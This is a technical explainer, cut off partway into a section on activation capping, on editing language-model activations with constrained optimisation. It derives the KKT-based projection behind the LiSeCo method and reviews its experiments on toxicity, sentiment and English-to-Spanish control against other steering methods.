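# Controlling the attributes of language model text with constrained activation edits

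## Activations, attributes and constrained optimisation

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token it computes long vectors of numbers called activations. An activation edit changes these vectors during generation, which changes the text. It leaves the model's weights as they are, so a user can turn it on or off, or strengthen it, for a single conversation. Researchers have used such edits to make text less toxic, more truthful or more cheerful, and to change it from English to Spanish or Chinese. Toxicity, truthfulness, sentiment and language are attributes, which are properties of the finished text that an attribute scorer, usually a separate classifier or a judge, can rate.

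It is hard to choose the size of an edit, because a small one may do nothing and a large one can ruin the prose. Constrained optimisation offers a way to choose, which is to write down a condition that the edited activation must satisfy and then make the smallest edit that satisfies it. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published the central optimality conditions in 1951, and William Karush had stated them in an unpublished master's thesis in 1939, but their use on the activations of language models is recent.

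### Activations and probes

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, is a stack of layers. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, a method for keeping a probe's score within a chosen range, describe its computation in a form that suits control:

$$x_0 = E(s), \qquad x_{l+1} = f_{l+1}(x_l), \qquad y = U(x_L).$$

Here $E$ turns the text so far, $s$, into a vector, each layer $f$ turns one activation into the next, and $U$ turns the last activation into scores for the possible next tokens. This is a simplification, since a real layer handles one activation per token and moves information between them. A layer also adds its result to the activation it received instead of replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. An edit $\theta_l$ changes $x_l$ to $\tilde x_l = x_l + \theta_l$ before the next layer runs, so all later layers compute with the changed value.

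To edit an attribute one has to find it first, and the standard tool for that is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it as a way to study what the intermediate layers of a network do. For a yes-or-no attribute a probe has the form

$$p(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^\top x + c),$$

where $w$ is a direction in activation space, $c$ is a constant, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained probes for truthfulness on LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They joined questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark to true and false answers, 5,918 pairs in all, and recorded the activations at the last token of each pair. Then they fitted one probe to each attention head, a unit within a layer that carries information between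 tokens. Many of the probes did no better than a coin toss. The best classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly.

Because the sigmoid is always increasing, limiting the probe's probability is equivalent to limiting the sum inside the sigmoid. Requiring $p(x) \le 0.3$ is the same as requiring $w^\top x + c \le -0.85$. The activations that meet this requirement form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Half-spaces are among the easiest sets to optimise over.

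All of this assumes that the attribute lies along a direction, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several versions of it. The strong version, that networks represent every feature as a direction, is false. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute but also hard to rely on, because evidence for one attribute, model and layer does not carry over to another. Whether a feature appears linear also depends heavily on how it is defined. On a small model trained to play the board game Othello, linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%.

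Even if a probe can measure an attribute, adding a vector may not modify it. Lee and colleagues point out that the best-known theory connecting measurement and modification covers only the final layer, whereas edits for sentiment and toxicity work best in the middle layers. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes a related distinction between storing a feature linearly and being able to read it linearly. An accurate toxicity probe is therefore good evidence that activations carry information about toxicity, but much weaker evidence that moving them along $w$ will make the text less toxic.

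### Fixed steering vectors

The simplest activation edit adds the same vector every time. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) proposed one such edit, Activation Addition (ActAdd), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. It runs the model on a pair of contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one activation from the other at a chosen layer, multiplies the difference by a coefficient, and adds the result to the activations of the user's prompt. Li and colleagues independently developed inference-time intervention (ITI). At every new token, it applies a shift, whose size the user picks, to the outputs of the attention heads with the most accurate probes. ITI raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, though stronger shifts reduced helpfulness.

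Both methods use a push whose size is set in advance. An activation already well inside the desired region is pushed as hard as one far outside it, and Cheng and Amo Alonso object that nothing checks whether the goal is already met. A fixed push can also raise perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model and is a rough gauge of fluency (lower is better). With a love-minus-hate vector on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Turner and colleagues cut average toxicity on one set of prompts from 0.127 to 0.101, but perplexity rose from 16.0 to 20.4. On material from the message board /pol/, toxicity fell only from 0.323 to 0.305, while perplexity rose from 19.3 to 48.0.

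Those figures alone do not show that the fixed size is at fault, since a badly chosen direction could do the same damage. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified transformer that the probability of most tokens first rises and then falls as the push grows, and that the peak comes at a different strength in each context. They found the same rise and fall in practical language models. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how a push can also accumulate over many tokens and carry activations away from their natural range, after which the text becomes repetitive.

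Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, came closer to isolating the effect of size by varying only the strength of the edit and keeping its direction constant. They pushed Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese and counted how often the next token was still not Chinese. On 10,000 tokens of web text, which differed from the text used for tuning, the untuned vector failed 18.7% of the time. The best single strength reduced failures to 8.2%. A rule that set the strength separately for each token, and applied no push where the output was typically Chinese already, reduced them to 6.6%. An oracle that used the best strength for every token reduced them to 3.9%. Most of the gain came from tuning a single strength. Adapting it to each token could reduce failures by at most another 4.3 percentage points, and the rule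 achieved a little over a third of that.

A better choice of size also won't fix a poor direction. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested fixed vectors on 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable where examples with and without the target behaviour separated cleanly along the vector. A constraint built on a direction where they overlap would have the same reliability problem.

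### The constrained problem and the KKT conditions

Let $x$ be the activation the model has computed and $\theta$ the edit. The general problem is

$$\min_\theta \ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x+\theta) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The objective is half the squared length of the edit, which has the same minimiser as the length itself and a simpler derivative. Each function $g_i$ expresses one constraint, for example "probe score minus limit". The activations that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set, and the solution is the minimum-norm edit, the shortest move into that set.

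To solve such a problem one attaches a number $\lambda_i$, a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint and adds everything up. The sum is the Lagrangian:

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(x+\theta).$$

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are four requirements on $\theta$ and $\lambda$ together:

1. Stationarity: $\theta + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla g_i(x+\theta) = 0$. The wish to stay put exactly balances the pressure from the constraints.
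2. Primal feasibility: $g_i(x+\theta) \le 0$. The edited activation satisfies every constraint.
3. Dual feasibility: $\lambda_i \ge 0$. A constraint can press the activation inwards, never outwards.
4. Complementary slackness: $\lambda_i\, g_i(x+\theta) = 0$. A constraint with room to spare exerts no pressure, so its multiplier is zero.

Where a condition is an equality instead of a limit, its multiplier may take either sign.

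These conditions settle the matter when the problem is convex. With the cost above, that means every $g_i$ is a convex function (linear ones qualify) and any equality constraints are linear. The proof is short enough to give for the inequality case. Suppose $\theta^*$ and $\lambda^*$ meet all four conditions, and let $\theta$ be any other feasible edit. Then

$$\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \ \ge\ L(\theta,\lambda^*) \ \ge\ L(\theta^*,\lambda^*) \ =\ \tfrac12\|\theta^*\|^2.$$

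The left-hand inequality holds because the multipliers are non-negative and the constraint values are not positive. The middle inequality holds because a convex function is lowest where its gradient is zero, and the final equality follows from complementary slackness. Therefore, no feasible edit is shorter than $\theta^*$.

Without convexity, an optimum must still meet the KKT conditions under mild assumptions, but points that are not optimal may meet them too. For example, in the problem of finding the point nearest to $(0.5, 0)$ on the circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, both $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ meet the conditions, though $(-1,0)$ is the farthest point on the circle. Some steering methods impose a similar constraint by fixing the length of the edited activation, which confines it to a sphere.

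### Projection onto a half-space

With a single linear constraint, $w^\top(x+\theta) \le b$, the conditions yield a formula. Stationarity reads $\theta + \lambda w = 0$, so the edit has to be $\theta = -\lambda w$, a move straight back along the probe direction. Two cases remain. If $w^\top x \le b$ already, then $\lambda = 0$ and $\theta = 0$ meet all four conditions. If $w^\top x > b$, a zero edit would be infeasible, so $\lambda$ must be positive, and complementary slackness puts the edited activation exactly on the boundary: $w^\top x - \lambda\|w\|^2 = b$. Solving for $\lambda$ and joining the two cases gives

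$$\lambda = \frac{\max(0,\ w^\top x - b)}{\|w\|^2}, \qquad \theta = -\lambda w.$$

This is the projection onto a half-space, a textbook result that Skaf (2005) sets out in a short script based on Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) derives it afresh from the KKT conditions for a lower limit, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

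For an activation with only two entries, $x = (3,1)$, a probe direction $w = (1,1)$ and a limit $b = 2$, the score is $3 + 1 = 4$, which is 2 over the limit. Since $\|w\|^2 = 2$, the multiplier is $\lambda = 2/2 = 1$. The edit is therefore $(-1,-1)$, and the result is $(2,0)$, whose score is exactly 2. The multiplier also gives the rate at which the minimum value of the objective falls as the limit is raised, so raising the limit from 2 to 2.1 would lower that value by about 0.1.

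A fixed steering vector of $(-1,-1)$ would move an activation at $(5,3)$, which scores 8, to $(4,2)$, still far over the limit. The projection moves it by $(-3,-3)$ instead. An activation at $(0,1)$ scores 1, which is already within the limit. The fixed vector would still move it to $(-1,0)$, while the projection leaves it unchanged.

With several linear constraints, the problem is still a quadratic program (a quadratic objective with linear constraints), but more than one constraint can bind at the same time, so finding the edit generally requires a numerical solver.

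### What data can supply

To set the constraint, researchers in most of this work train a probe on labelled examples, take $w$ from it, and choose the limit themselves.

A method can also learn how heavily to penalise movement in each direction. The squared length $\|\theta\|^2$ penalises every direction in activation space equally, though some may do more harm than others. Replacing it with $\theta^\top M \theta$, where the matrix $M$ sets the penalty for each direction, makes the edit a multiple of $-M^{-1}w$. If the penalty in the example above is four times as large along the second coordinate as along the first, the edit with the smallest penalty is $(-1.6, -0.4)$ instead of $(-1,-1)$. It reaches the same score of 2 but moves less along the second coordinate. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) takes its weights from the covariance of activations, which measures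 how they vary together in data.

The remaining candidate is the edit map, the function that takes an activation to its edited version. Cheng and Amo Alonso describe AcT as learning a transport map from one distribution of outputs to another, such as from toxic to non-toxic, and applying that map during generation. Such a map can treat different activations differently without solving an optimisation problem at run time. However, it does not check the individual activation it is editing, because it was fitted to distributions.

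### Two earlier methods

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) had already used the half-space formula to keep a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, within safety limits even while it was learning. Such an agent might control a robot or a data centre's cooling. The researchers first trained a network on logs of random actions to predict how each action would change a safety signal such as temperature, and they made the prediction linear in the action. A "safety layer" then replaced each proposed action with the nearest one that kept the predicted signal within its limit. They assumed that at most one limit binds at a time, so the KKT conditions gave the projection above, with the action in place of the activation. In their simulated tasks, the agent never violated a constraint during training.

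Dalal and colleagues had first tried a more flexible, non-linear model of the safety signal, with violations added to the objective as a penalty. This also worked, but it needed gradient descent at every step, a hand-tuned weight for each constraint and carefully chosen step sizes, and it could settle in a local minimum. A predicted temperature can soon be checked with a thermometer, but in text generation a probe's score is only a proxy for an attribute of text that does not exist yet.

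*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) puts the attribute in the objective. Its method, PPLM, pairs the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 with an attribute model, which is either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier. Before each new token, PPLM takes 3 to 10 gradient steps on the stored keys and values, the intermediate results through which earlier tokens influence later ones, to raise the probability of the attribute. These steps alone soon produce unrealistic text, so PPLM also penalises departures from the unedited model's predictions and blends the edited and unedited predictions when it samples a token. PPLM sets no attribute score at which the steps must stop, so how far it moves the text towards the attribute depends on the step size, the number of steps and the weight of the penalty.

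One recent descendant of the approach, *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), maximises a learned attribute score, with an optional penalty on distance from the original activation. The direction of its edit depends on the activation because the score is nonlinear. With a linear score and no penalty, a step of the method reduces to adding a fixed steering vector. A linear score also gives a fixed vector when distance is penalised, since minimising the Lagrangian $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 + \lambda\, w^\top(x+\theta)$ with $\lambda$ fixed in advance gives $\theta = -\lambda w$ for every $x$. Under a constraint, the direction is the same, but $\lambda$ is computed separately for each activation and is zero whenever the activation already satisfies the constraint.

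## LiSeCo: keeping a probe's score within a chosen range

Linear Semantic Control, or LiSeCo, applies the half-space projection to a language model as it generates each token. In most layers, it computes the probe's score and edits the activation only if the score lies outside a range the user has chosen. The method first appeared in 2024. Cheng and Amo Alonso's 2026 version of the paper replaces one of the models and extends the earlier work on toxicity and sentiment with a new task, switching the output from English to Spanish.

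### Steering and control

Cheng and Amo Alonso distinguish steering from control. They use "steering" for pushing activations towards a desirable region, and "control" for bringing them into a region that the user has defined beforehand. Control requires an edit that depends on the current activation and is guaranteed to move it into that region.

LiSeCo takes its vocabulary from control engineering, which studies how to keep a changing system within limits. The system is the language model, its state is the activation of the token being generated, the edit is the control input, and each layer is one time step. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey of work combining the two fields, likens LiSeCo to a sensor and a controller. Researchers train the probes in advance, and the probes' readings determine the edits during generation. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*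 (2025) adopts the distinction between steering and control, but describes LiSeCo as limited to linear approximations.

The survey also correctly credits LiSeCo with provable guarantees, but these concern a region of activation space. According to a lemma in Cheng and Amo Alonso's appendix, they would extend to the text only if the probe agreed with the attribute scorer at every possible activation.

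### The problem over all layers

Suppose that each controlled layer $l$ has its own probe, $p_l(x) = \nu(w_l^\top x)$, where $\nu$ is a strictly increasing function such as the sigmoid. (The probe's constant $c$ only shifts the limits, so the formulas omit it.) The user chooses a lowest score $\alpha_{\min}$ and a highest score $\alpha_{\max}$. Written for all layers at once, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_L}\ \sum_l \|\theta_l\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{l+1} = f_{l+1}(x_l+\theta_l), \qquad \alpha_{\min} \le \nu\big(w_l^\top(x_l+\theta_l)\big) \le \alpha_{\max}.$$

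The sum is the total amount of editing. The equality describes how the model turns each edited activation into the next one, and the inequalities keep every controlled layer's score in the range.

The equality makes the problem intractable. A transformer layer is far from linear, so the problem is not convex and the KKT conditions no longer guarantee the best solution. The problem is also large. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in each activation, so editing every layer involves about 130,000 unknowns. A numerical solver would have to run the network forwards and backwards many times to produce a single token.

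LiSeCo avoids all this by solving each layer separately. It takes the activation $x_l$ that arrives at a layer as given, ignores what the edit will do further on, and solves

$$\min_{\theta_l}\ \|\theta_l\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_{\min} \le \nu\big(w_l^\top(x_l+\theta_l)\big) \le \alpha_{\max}.$$

The model then computes the next layer from the edited activation, and LiSeCo repeats the calculation there. Each layer's problem starts from an activation that already includes the effects of earlier edits, so all the inequalities of the full problem hold. However, the relaxation doesn't guarantee the shortest total edit. Each edit is the shortest for its own layer, but editing an earlier layer differently might have avoided a larger edit later.

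Choosing edits layer by layer can lead to much larger edits than necessary, as an example with one number per activation shows. Suppose the first layer outputs 1, the second layer triples its input, and the upper limits are 1 after the first layer and 1.5 after the second. The layer-by-layer method makes no edit after the first layer, because 1 is allowed. The second layer then outputs 3, which needs an edit of $-1.5$, so the sum of squared edits is $2.25$. Solving for both layers together gives edits of $-0.45$ and $-0.15$. The second layer receives $0.55$ and outputs $1.65$, which the second edit lowers to $1.5$. The sum of squared edits is then $0.225$, a tenth as much. The joint problem is easy here because tripling is linear.

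### The closed-form edit

Even the problem for a single layer does not look convex at first. The sigmoid curves upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones, so the score is not a convex function of the edit, and the proof that KKT points are optimal does not apply directly. The remedy is the same as for a single limit on a probe. Since $\nu$ is strictly increasing, applying its inverse throughout leaves the same edits feasible and makes both constraints linear:

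$$\nu^{-1}(\alpha_{\min}) \ \le\ w_l^\top(x_l+\theta_l)\ \le\ \nu^{-1}(\alpha_{\max}).$$

For the sigmoid, $\nu^{-1}(\alpha) = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, called the logit. The feasible set is now a slab, the space between two parallel flat boundaries. Because the cost is convex and the constraints are linear, any edit that meets the KKT conditions is optimal. There is only one such edit because the squared length is strictly convex.

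To find it, halve the cost as before and write $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ for the multipliers of the upper and lower limits. Stationarity gives $\theta_l = (\lambda_{\min} - \lambda_{\max})\,w_l$, so the edit lies along the probe direction. An activation cannot sit on both boundaries at once if the limits differ, and complementary slackness therefore makes at least one multiplier zero. Three cases remain:

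$$\theta_l^* = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\nu^{-1}(\alpha_{\max}) - w_l^\top x_l}{\|w_l\|^2}\, w_l & \text{if } \nu(w_l^\top x_l) > \alpha_{\max},\\[2ex] \dfrac{\nu^{-1}(\alpha_{\min}) - w_l^\top x_l}{\|w_l\|^2}\, w_l & \text{if } \nu(w_l^\top x_l) < \alpha_{\min},\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The edit moves an activation whose score is outside the range to the nearer boundary of the slab and leaves an activation inside the slab unchanged. If the user sets $\alpha_{\min}$ to 0, its logit is minus infinity, so the lower limit disappears and the formula becomes the projection onto a single half-space.

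Suppose a toxicity probe outputs 3 before the sigmoid, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95, and its weight vector has length 2. The user wants a probability of at most 0.1, whose logit is $-2.197$. The edit is the weight vector multiplied by $(-2.197 - 3)/4 = -1.299$, so its length is $1.299 \times 2 = 2.6$. A limit of 0.01 would require a length of 3.8, and a limit of 0.005 a length of 4.15. Once the limit is low, each further tenfold reduction adds about the same length, roughly 1.2 in this example, so even very strict limits do not make the edit extremely large.

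The length of the edit depends on the probe's weights as well as on the limit. Doubling $w_l$ without changing its direction leaves the probe's yes-or-no decisions unchanged, but halves the distance between the decision boundary and the point where the probe's predicted probability of toxicity reaches 0.1. A limit of 0.1 can therefore move the activation further into the non-toxic region with one probe than with another, depending on how training scaled the weights.

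Cheng and Amo Alonso's printed proof contains two errors that matter to anyone who implements the method from it. The final formula in the appendix has $\nu(\alpha_{\max})$ and $\nu(\alpha_{\min})$ where it needs the inverses. In the example above, the formula as printed gives a target probe output of $\nu(0.1) = 0.525$ instead of $-2.197$, and the edited activation would score 0.63, more than six times the limit. The proof also attaches the positive multiplier to the upper limit when the lower one is violated. Neither error affects the result, and a later appendix gives the formula with the inverse.

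### Limiting the edit instead of the attribute

The same ingredients allow a reversed problem, in which the user limits the size of the edit and asks for the lowest attribute score within that limit:

$$\min_{\theta_l}\ \nu\big(w_l^\top(x_l+\theta_l)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta_l\|^2 \le \beta.$$

Cheng and Amo Alonso call this the naturalness-first formulation, since a cap on the edit protects the prose first and reduces toxicity only as far as the cap permits. Because $\nu$ is increasing, one can minimise $w_l^\top\theta_l$ instead. The Lagrangian is $w_l^\top(x_l+\theta_l) + \lambda(\|\theta_l\|^2 - \beta)$, and stationarity reads $w_l + 2\lambda\theta_l = 0$. The edit must then point against $w_l$ and use the whole allowance:

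$$\theta_l^* = -\sqrt{\beta}\,\frac{w_l}{\|w_l\|}.$$

The appendix prints this solution without the minus sign, which would make the text as toxic as the allowance permits.

The solution does not depend on the activation $x_l$, so the reversed problem leads back to a fixed steering vector, whose direction comes from a probe. With a weight vector of length 2 and an allowance of 2.6, the edit lowers every activation's probe output by 5.2. This takes the output in the example from 3 to the desired $-2.2$, but is too little or too much for other activations. The choice of formulation depends on whether the user can more easily specify an acceptable level of the attribute or an acceptable amount of disturbance.

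### Two other methods in the same notation

Cheng and Amo Alonso compare their formula with that of AcT, the transport method, and also use its linear version, Linear-AcT, as a baseline. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which reproduces Linear-AcT for its own experiments, explains that the method fits a scale and a shift for each coordinate of the activation, mapping values from source texts (such as toxic ones) to values from target texts. A strength setting controls how far each activation moves toward its mapped value.

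Both edits have the form $\theta_l = M_l x_l + \beta_l$, a matrix times the activation plus a constant vector. In Linear-AcT the matrix is diagonal, so every coordinate moves on its own and most of them move at least a little. In LiSeCo, when the upper limit is violated,

$$M_l = -\frac{w_l w_l^\top}{\|w_l\|^2}, \qquad \beta_l = \frac{\nu^{-1}(\alpha_{\max})}{\|w_l\|^2}\,w_l,$$

and both are zero when the score is in range. This matrix has rank one, which means that all movement takes place along a single direction. LiSeCo can also move activations either way, up to a minimum or down to a maximum, whereas a fitted transport map goes one way only. On the other hand, Linear-AcT can change the spread of every coordinate, which no edit along a single direction can do.

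The researchers say LiSeCo has an advantage over AcT because a probe needs no aligned pairs of source and target texts. This seems to overstate the difference, since transport in one dimension matches two sets of values by rank rather than by meaning. They also observe that AcT needs examples from the extremes of the distribution and interpolates poorly without them.

They also show that low-rank representation fine-tuning (LoReFT) solves a minimum-norm problem. LoReFT edits an activation by $\theta = R^\top(Wx + b - Rx)$, where $R$ is a matrix with a few perpendicular rows of length 1. This is the shortest edit that satisfies $R(x+\theta) = Wx + b$, because stationarity confines the edit to combinations of the rows of $R$ and the equality then fixes their coefficients. This equality constraint binds for every activation and has a target set by training, whereas in LiSeCo the user sets the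 target and the constraint often does not bind.

### Models, probes and prompts

The 2026 experiments used three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. For toxicity, Cheng and Amo Alonso trained the probes on labelled online comments. For sentiment, they combined film reviews, tweets, and Yelp and Amazon reviews, left out the three-star ratings and reduced the labels to negative and not negative. Each of these two tasks had 24,000 training texts. They trained the language probes to distinguish English from Spanish using only about 1,600 sentences from a collection of translations.

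Every layer received its own probe, which took about two minutes to train. On held-out texts, probes in the middle layers reached about 90% accuracy for toxicity, above 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language. On Llama, toxicity probes trained on as few as 250 texts lost little accuracy on 6,000 held-out texts. With accuracy just above 80%, the sentiment probe misclassifies almost one text in five, and LiSeCo enforces the probe's boundary exactly even where it is wrong.

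Accuracy appeared to level off at around layer 8, so the researchers controlled the layers from there on. They tested each model on between 160 and 500 prompts, chosen so that half of the continuations had the unwanted attribute (toxic, negative or English) when no edit was made. Neural classifiers that had no part in computing the edits scored the finished texts.

### From activation scores to text

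To test control in activation space, the researchers set target ranges for the probe's score, each 0.02 wide, from just above 0 to just below 1. For all three models and all three attributes, the edited activations' scores landed in the chosen range. This confirms that the code implements the formula correctly. The result was almost guaranteed, because the same probes defined the constraint and scored the activations.

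The real test is how external classifiers score the text. In every model, the share of texts they rated toxic, negative or English declined steadily as the target fell. A user can therefore adjust the target during generation, in either direction, with a predictable effect.

The target score, however, does not match the share of texts that show the attribute. If it did, a target of 0.1 would leave about one text in ten toxic. For toxicity and sentiment, even the most extreme targets did not remove the attribute from every text or produce it in every text. Results for language covered the full range from 0 to 1, those for sentiment covered less of it, and those for toxicity covered the least. The form of the labels does not explain this ranking, since language and toxicity both have more or less yes-or-no labels but ranked at opposite ends. Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that an attribute that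 can be read linearly cannot always be controlled linearly.

The 2024 version of the paper compared the probes' scores of whole texts with an external classifier's toxicity scores. The rank correlation was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and 0.06, indistinguishable from zero, for Pythia, an older open model. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the texts identically.) The chosen limit acted as a ceiling on the share of toxic texts, as it should in theory, only in Mistral. All of these probes had classified held-out texts with 86 to 90% accuracy, and Pythia's were the most accurate. Accuracy on labelled comments is thus a poor guide to how well a probe scores the model's own text, although the results rest on only 25 to 37 toxic continuations per model.

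In one example, the models were given an opening about publishing "the most unbelievable stories" every Monday. The unedited Mistral continued with readers' tales of "climbing stupidity". With a limit of 0.1, it still wrote about climbing stupidity in almost the same words, and with a limit of 0.01, the phrase became "climbing weirdness and hubris". The unedited Gemma wrote a news item about a teacher charged with sexual assault. With a limit of 0.1, it wrote about a man in India who hid stolen gold bars under his bed, and with a limit of 0.01, about a man in Russia who stole a cow and tried to sell it as a pet dog.

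### Which layers to edit

The researchers also varied which layers LiSeCo edits when switching text from English to Spanish. The table gives the external classifier's average probability that the text is Spanish, with perplexity in brackets.

| Edited layers | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.437 (10.6) | 0.456 (10.2) | 0.467 (16.2) |
| Middle only | 0.783 (9.0) | 0.456 (11.1) | 0.574 (8.6) |
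| Last only | 0.400 (8.6) | 0.446 (10.6) | 0.416 (7.8) |
| All before layer 8 | 0.803 (14.1) | 0.456 (10.7) | 0.763 (19.5) |
| Layer 8 onwards | 0.987 (11.0) | 0.919 (10.6) | 0.988 (11.8) |
| All | 0.987 (21.5) | 0.964 (10.4) | 0.975 (41.8) |

Editing from layer 8 onwards gives Llama and Mistral the best balance between Spanish output and perplexity. Editing the early layers too doesn't make them write more Spanish, but it doubles Llama's perplexity and more than triples Mistral's, possibly because those layers are still assembling the meaning of the input. The general advice doesn't account for Gemma, which wrote more Spanish at a slightly lower perplexity when all its layers were edited.

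In every single-layer row, the edited layer's probe score is within the limit by construction. When only the last layer is edited, the probe there classifies the activation as almost certainly Spanish, but the text is Spanish less than half the time. The edit satisfies the constraint exactly but has almost no effect on the language of the text, presumably because the direction that separates the two languages at that layer does not determine the next word.

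### Comparison with ActAdd and Linear-AcT

Cheng and Amo Alonso plotted each method's texts by attribute score and perplexity, using the best setting they had found for each method. For LiSeCo, this was a range from 0 to 0.005. On prompts that would otherwise have led to English text, LiSeCo switched to Spanish almost perfectly and had the lowest perplexity of the methods. At reducing negative sentiment, it did about as well as Linear-AcT and better than the rest on both measures. The researchers describe LiSeCo as competitive overall, which is fair because it clearly beats ActAdd, but whether it beats Linear-AcT depends on the task.

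It is harder to say how much of LiSeCo's lead over ActAdd comes from constrained optimisation. The ActAdd baseline used one pair of words per task ("toxicity" and "kindness", for example), three candidate layers and six strengths, and it edited one layer at the first token position. LiSeCo edited every layer from the eighth on, for each token it generated. When LiSeCo was limited to one layer, its best result on Llama fell from 0.987 to 0.783, and its best on Gemma fell to 0.456, so part of its advantage may come from editing more layers. The ActAdd texts also tended to break down into repeated tokens at strengths of 1 and above, and the best setting, strength 1 at layer 15, was at the bottom of that range. A finer search might have found a better setting.

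Perplexity is a flawed measure here too. In the 2024 version, annotators who did not know which method had produced a text rated its naturalness from 1 to 5, and their ratings did not correlate with perplexity, because text that repeats itself in a loop is highly predictable and so has low perplexity. This flaw favours methods that produce loops, so it cannot explain LiSeCo's lead over ActAdd. The annotators also found LiSeCo's text natural and ActAdd's degenerate. However, small differences in perplexity between LiSeCo and Linear-AcT are weak evidence about how the texts read.

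A constraint helps most clearly in the other half of the test set, where the unedited text was already acceptable. LiSeCo left the distribution of attribute scores and perplexities there nearly unchanged, as complementary slackness predicts. ActAdd made the text less natural, and so did Linear-AcT to a lesser extent, because both apply their edit whether or not the text needs it. LiSeCo can still edit acceptable text, though. With a limit of 0.005, it edits an activation to which the probe gives a 2% chance of being toxic, and it makes no edits to a text only if the probe's score is below the limit at every controlled layer for every token.

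These checks slow generation somewhat. In the 2024 version, with the limit set to 0.1, LiSeCo took 8 to 17% longer per token than the unedited model. On Llama, the average time per token rose from 0.113 seconds to 0.132 with LiSeCo and 0.118 with ActAdd.

### Text unlike the training data

The guarantee depends on probes that Cheng and Amo Alonso fitted to one kind of text. To test other kinds, they applied the same English-to-Spanish probes and best limits to 100 samples each of English poems, proceedings of the European Parliament and computer code. The figures are again average probabilities that the output is Spanish.

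| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Llama's and Mistral's scores hardly dropped, and on code they wrote the comments in Spanish. Gemma's score fell from 0.913 to 0.607 on parliamentary text and to 0.287 on code. It often wrote in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese, and one of its code samples has comments in Portuguese. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, suggest that a probe trained on two languages has to place all the others on one side or the other, which could explain this result. If Portuguese lies on the Spanish side, an activation can satisfy the constraint and still produce Portuguese.

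The two larger models' results on language are encouraging, but language is the easiest of the three attributes. Its probes are almost never wrong, and its text covers the whole range of settings. These results are little evidence of how well the method controls toxicity or sentiment, where the probes were weaker even on familiar text.

### Stated limitations

Cheng and Amo Alonso note that LiSeCo needs labelled examples to train its probes, and that its performance is limited by the quality of those probes and their training data. They therefore advise training on text that resembles the intended use, and add that every steering method that learns from data has the same limitation. They also note that the attribute must be linearly represented, which users have to verify by checking that probes predict it well. The results of the single-layer edits suggest that accurate probes don't guarantee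 successful steering.

LiSeCo currently handles only attributes with two values, such as toxic or not toxic. It would need an extension to handle a choice among English, Spanish and Chinese. The researchers leave that extension, and the use of several constraints at once, to future work.

LiSeCo also worked less well on prompts that already showed the unwanted attribute. Llama and Mistral usually changed to Spanish straight after an English prompt, but Gemma took several tokens. Asked to continue a sentence about flights, it switched to Spanish partway through "You can also take a vuelo de avión". LiSeCo edits activations only for the token being generated, so the activations of the English prompt stay unchanged and continue to influence what follows, which may explain the delay. Cheng and Amo Alonso recommend the method for keeping a text out of an undesirable region, but leave open when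 it can bring back a text already in one.

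## Limits on one side: activation capping and barrier steering

LiSeCo keeps a probe's score between two limits, but often one limit is enough. A developer needs only a minimum to keep a chatbot to its usual manner or to make a model pay attention to an image. Activation capping and barrier steering, both from 2026, each impose one limit along one direction and edit an activation only when it crosses that limit.

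### Capping as a projection

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced activation capping with the update

$$x \leftarrow x - v\,\min(v^\top x - \tau,\ 0),$$

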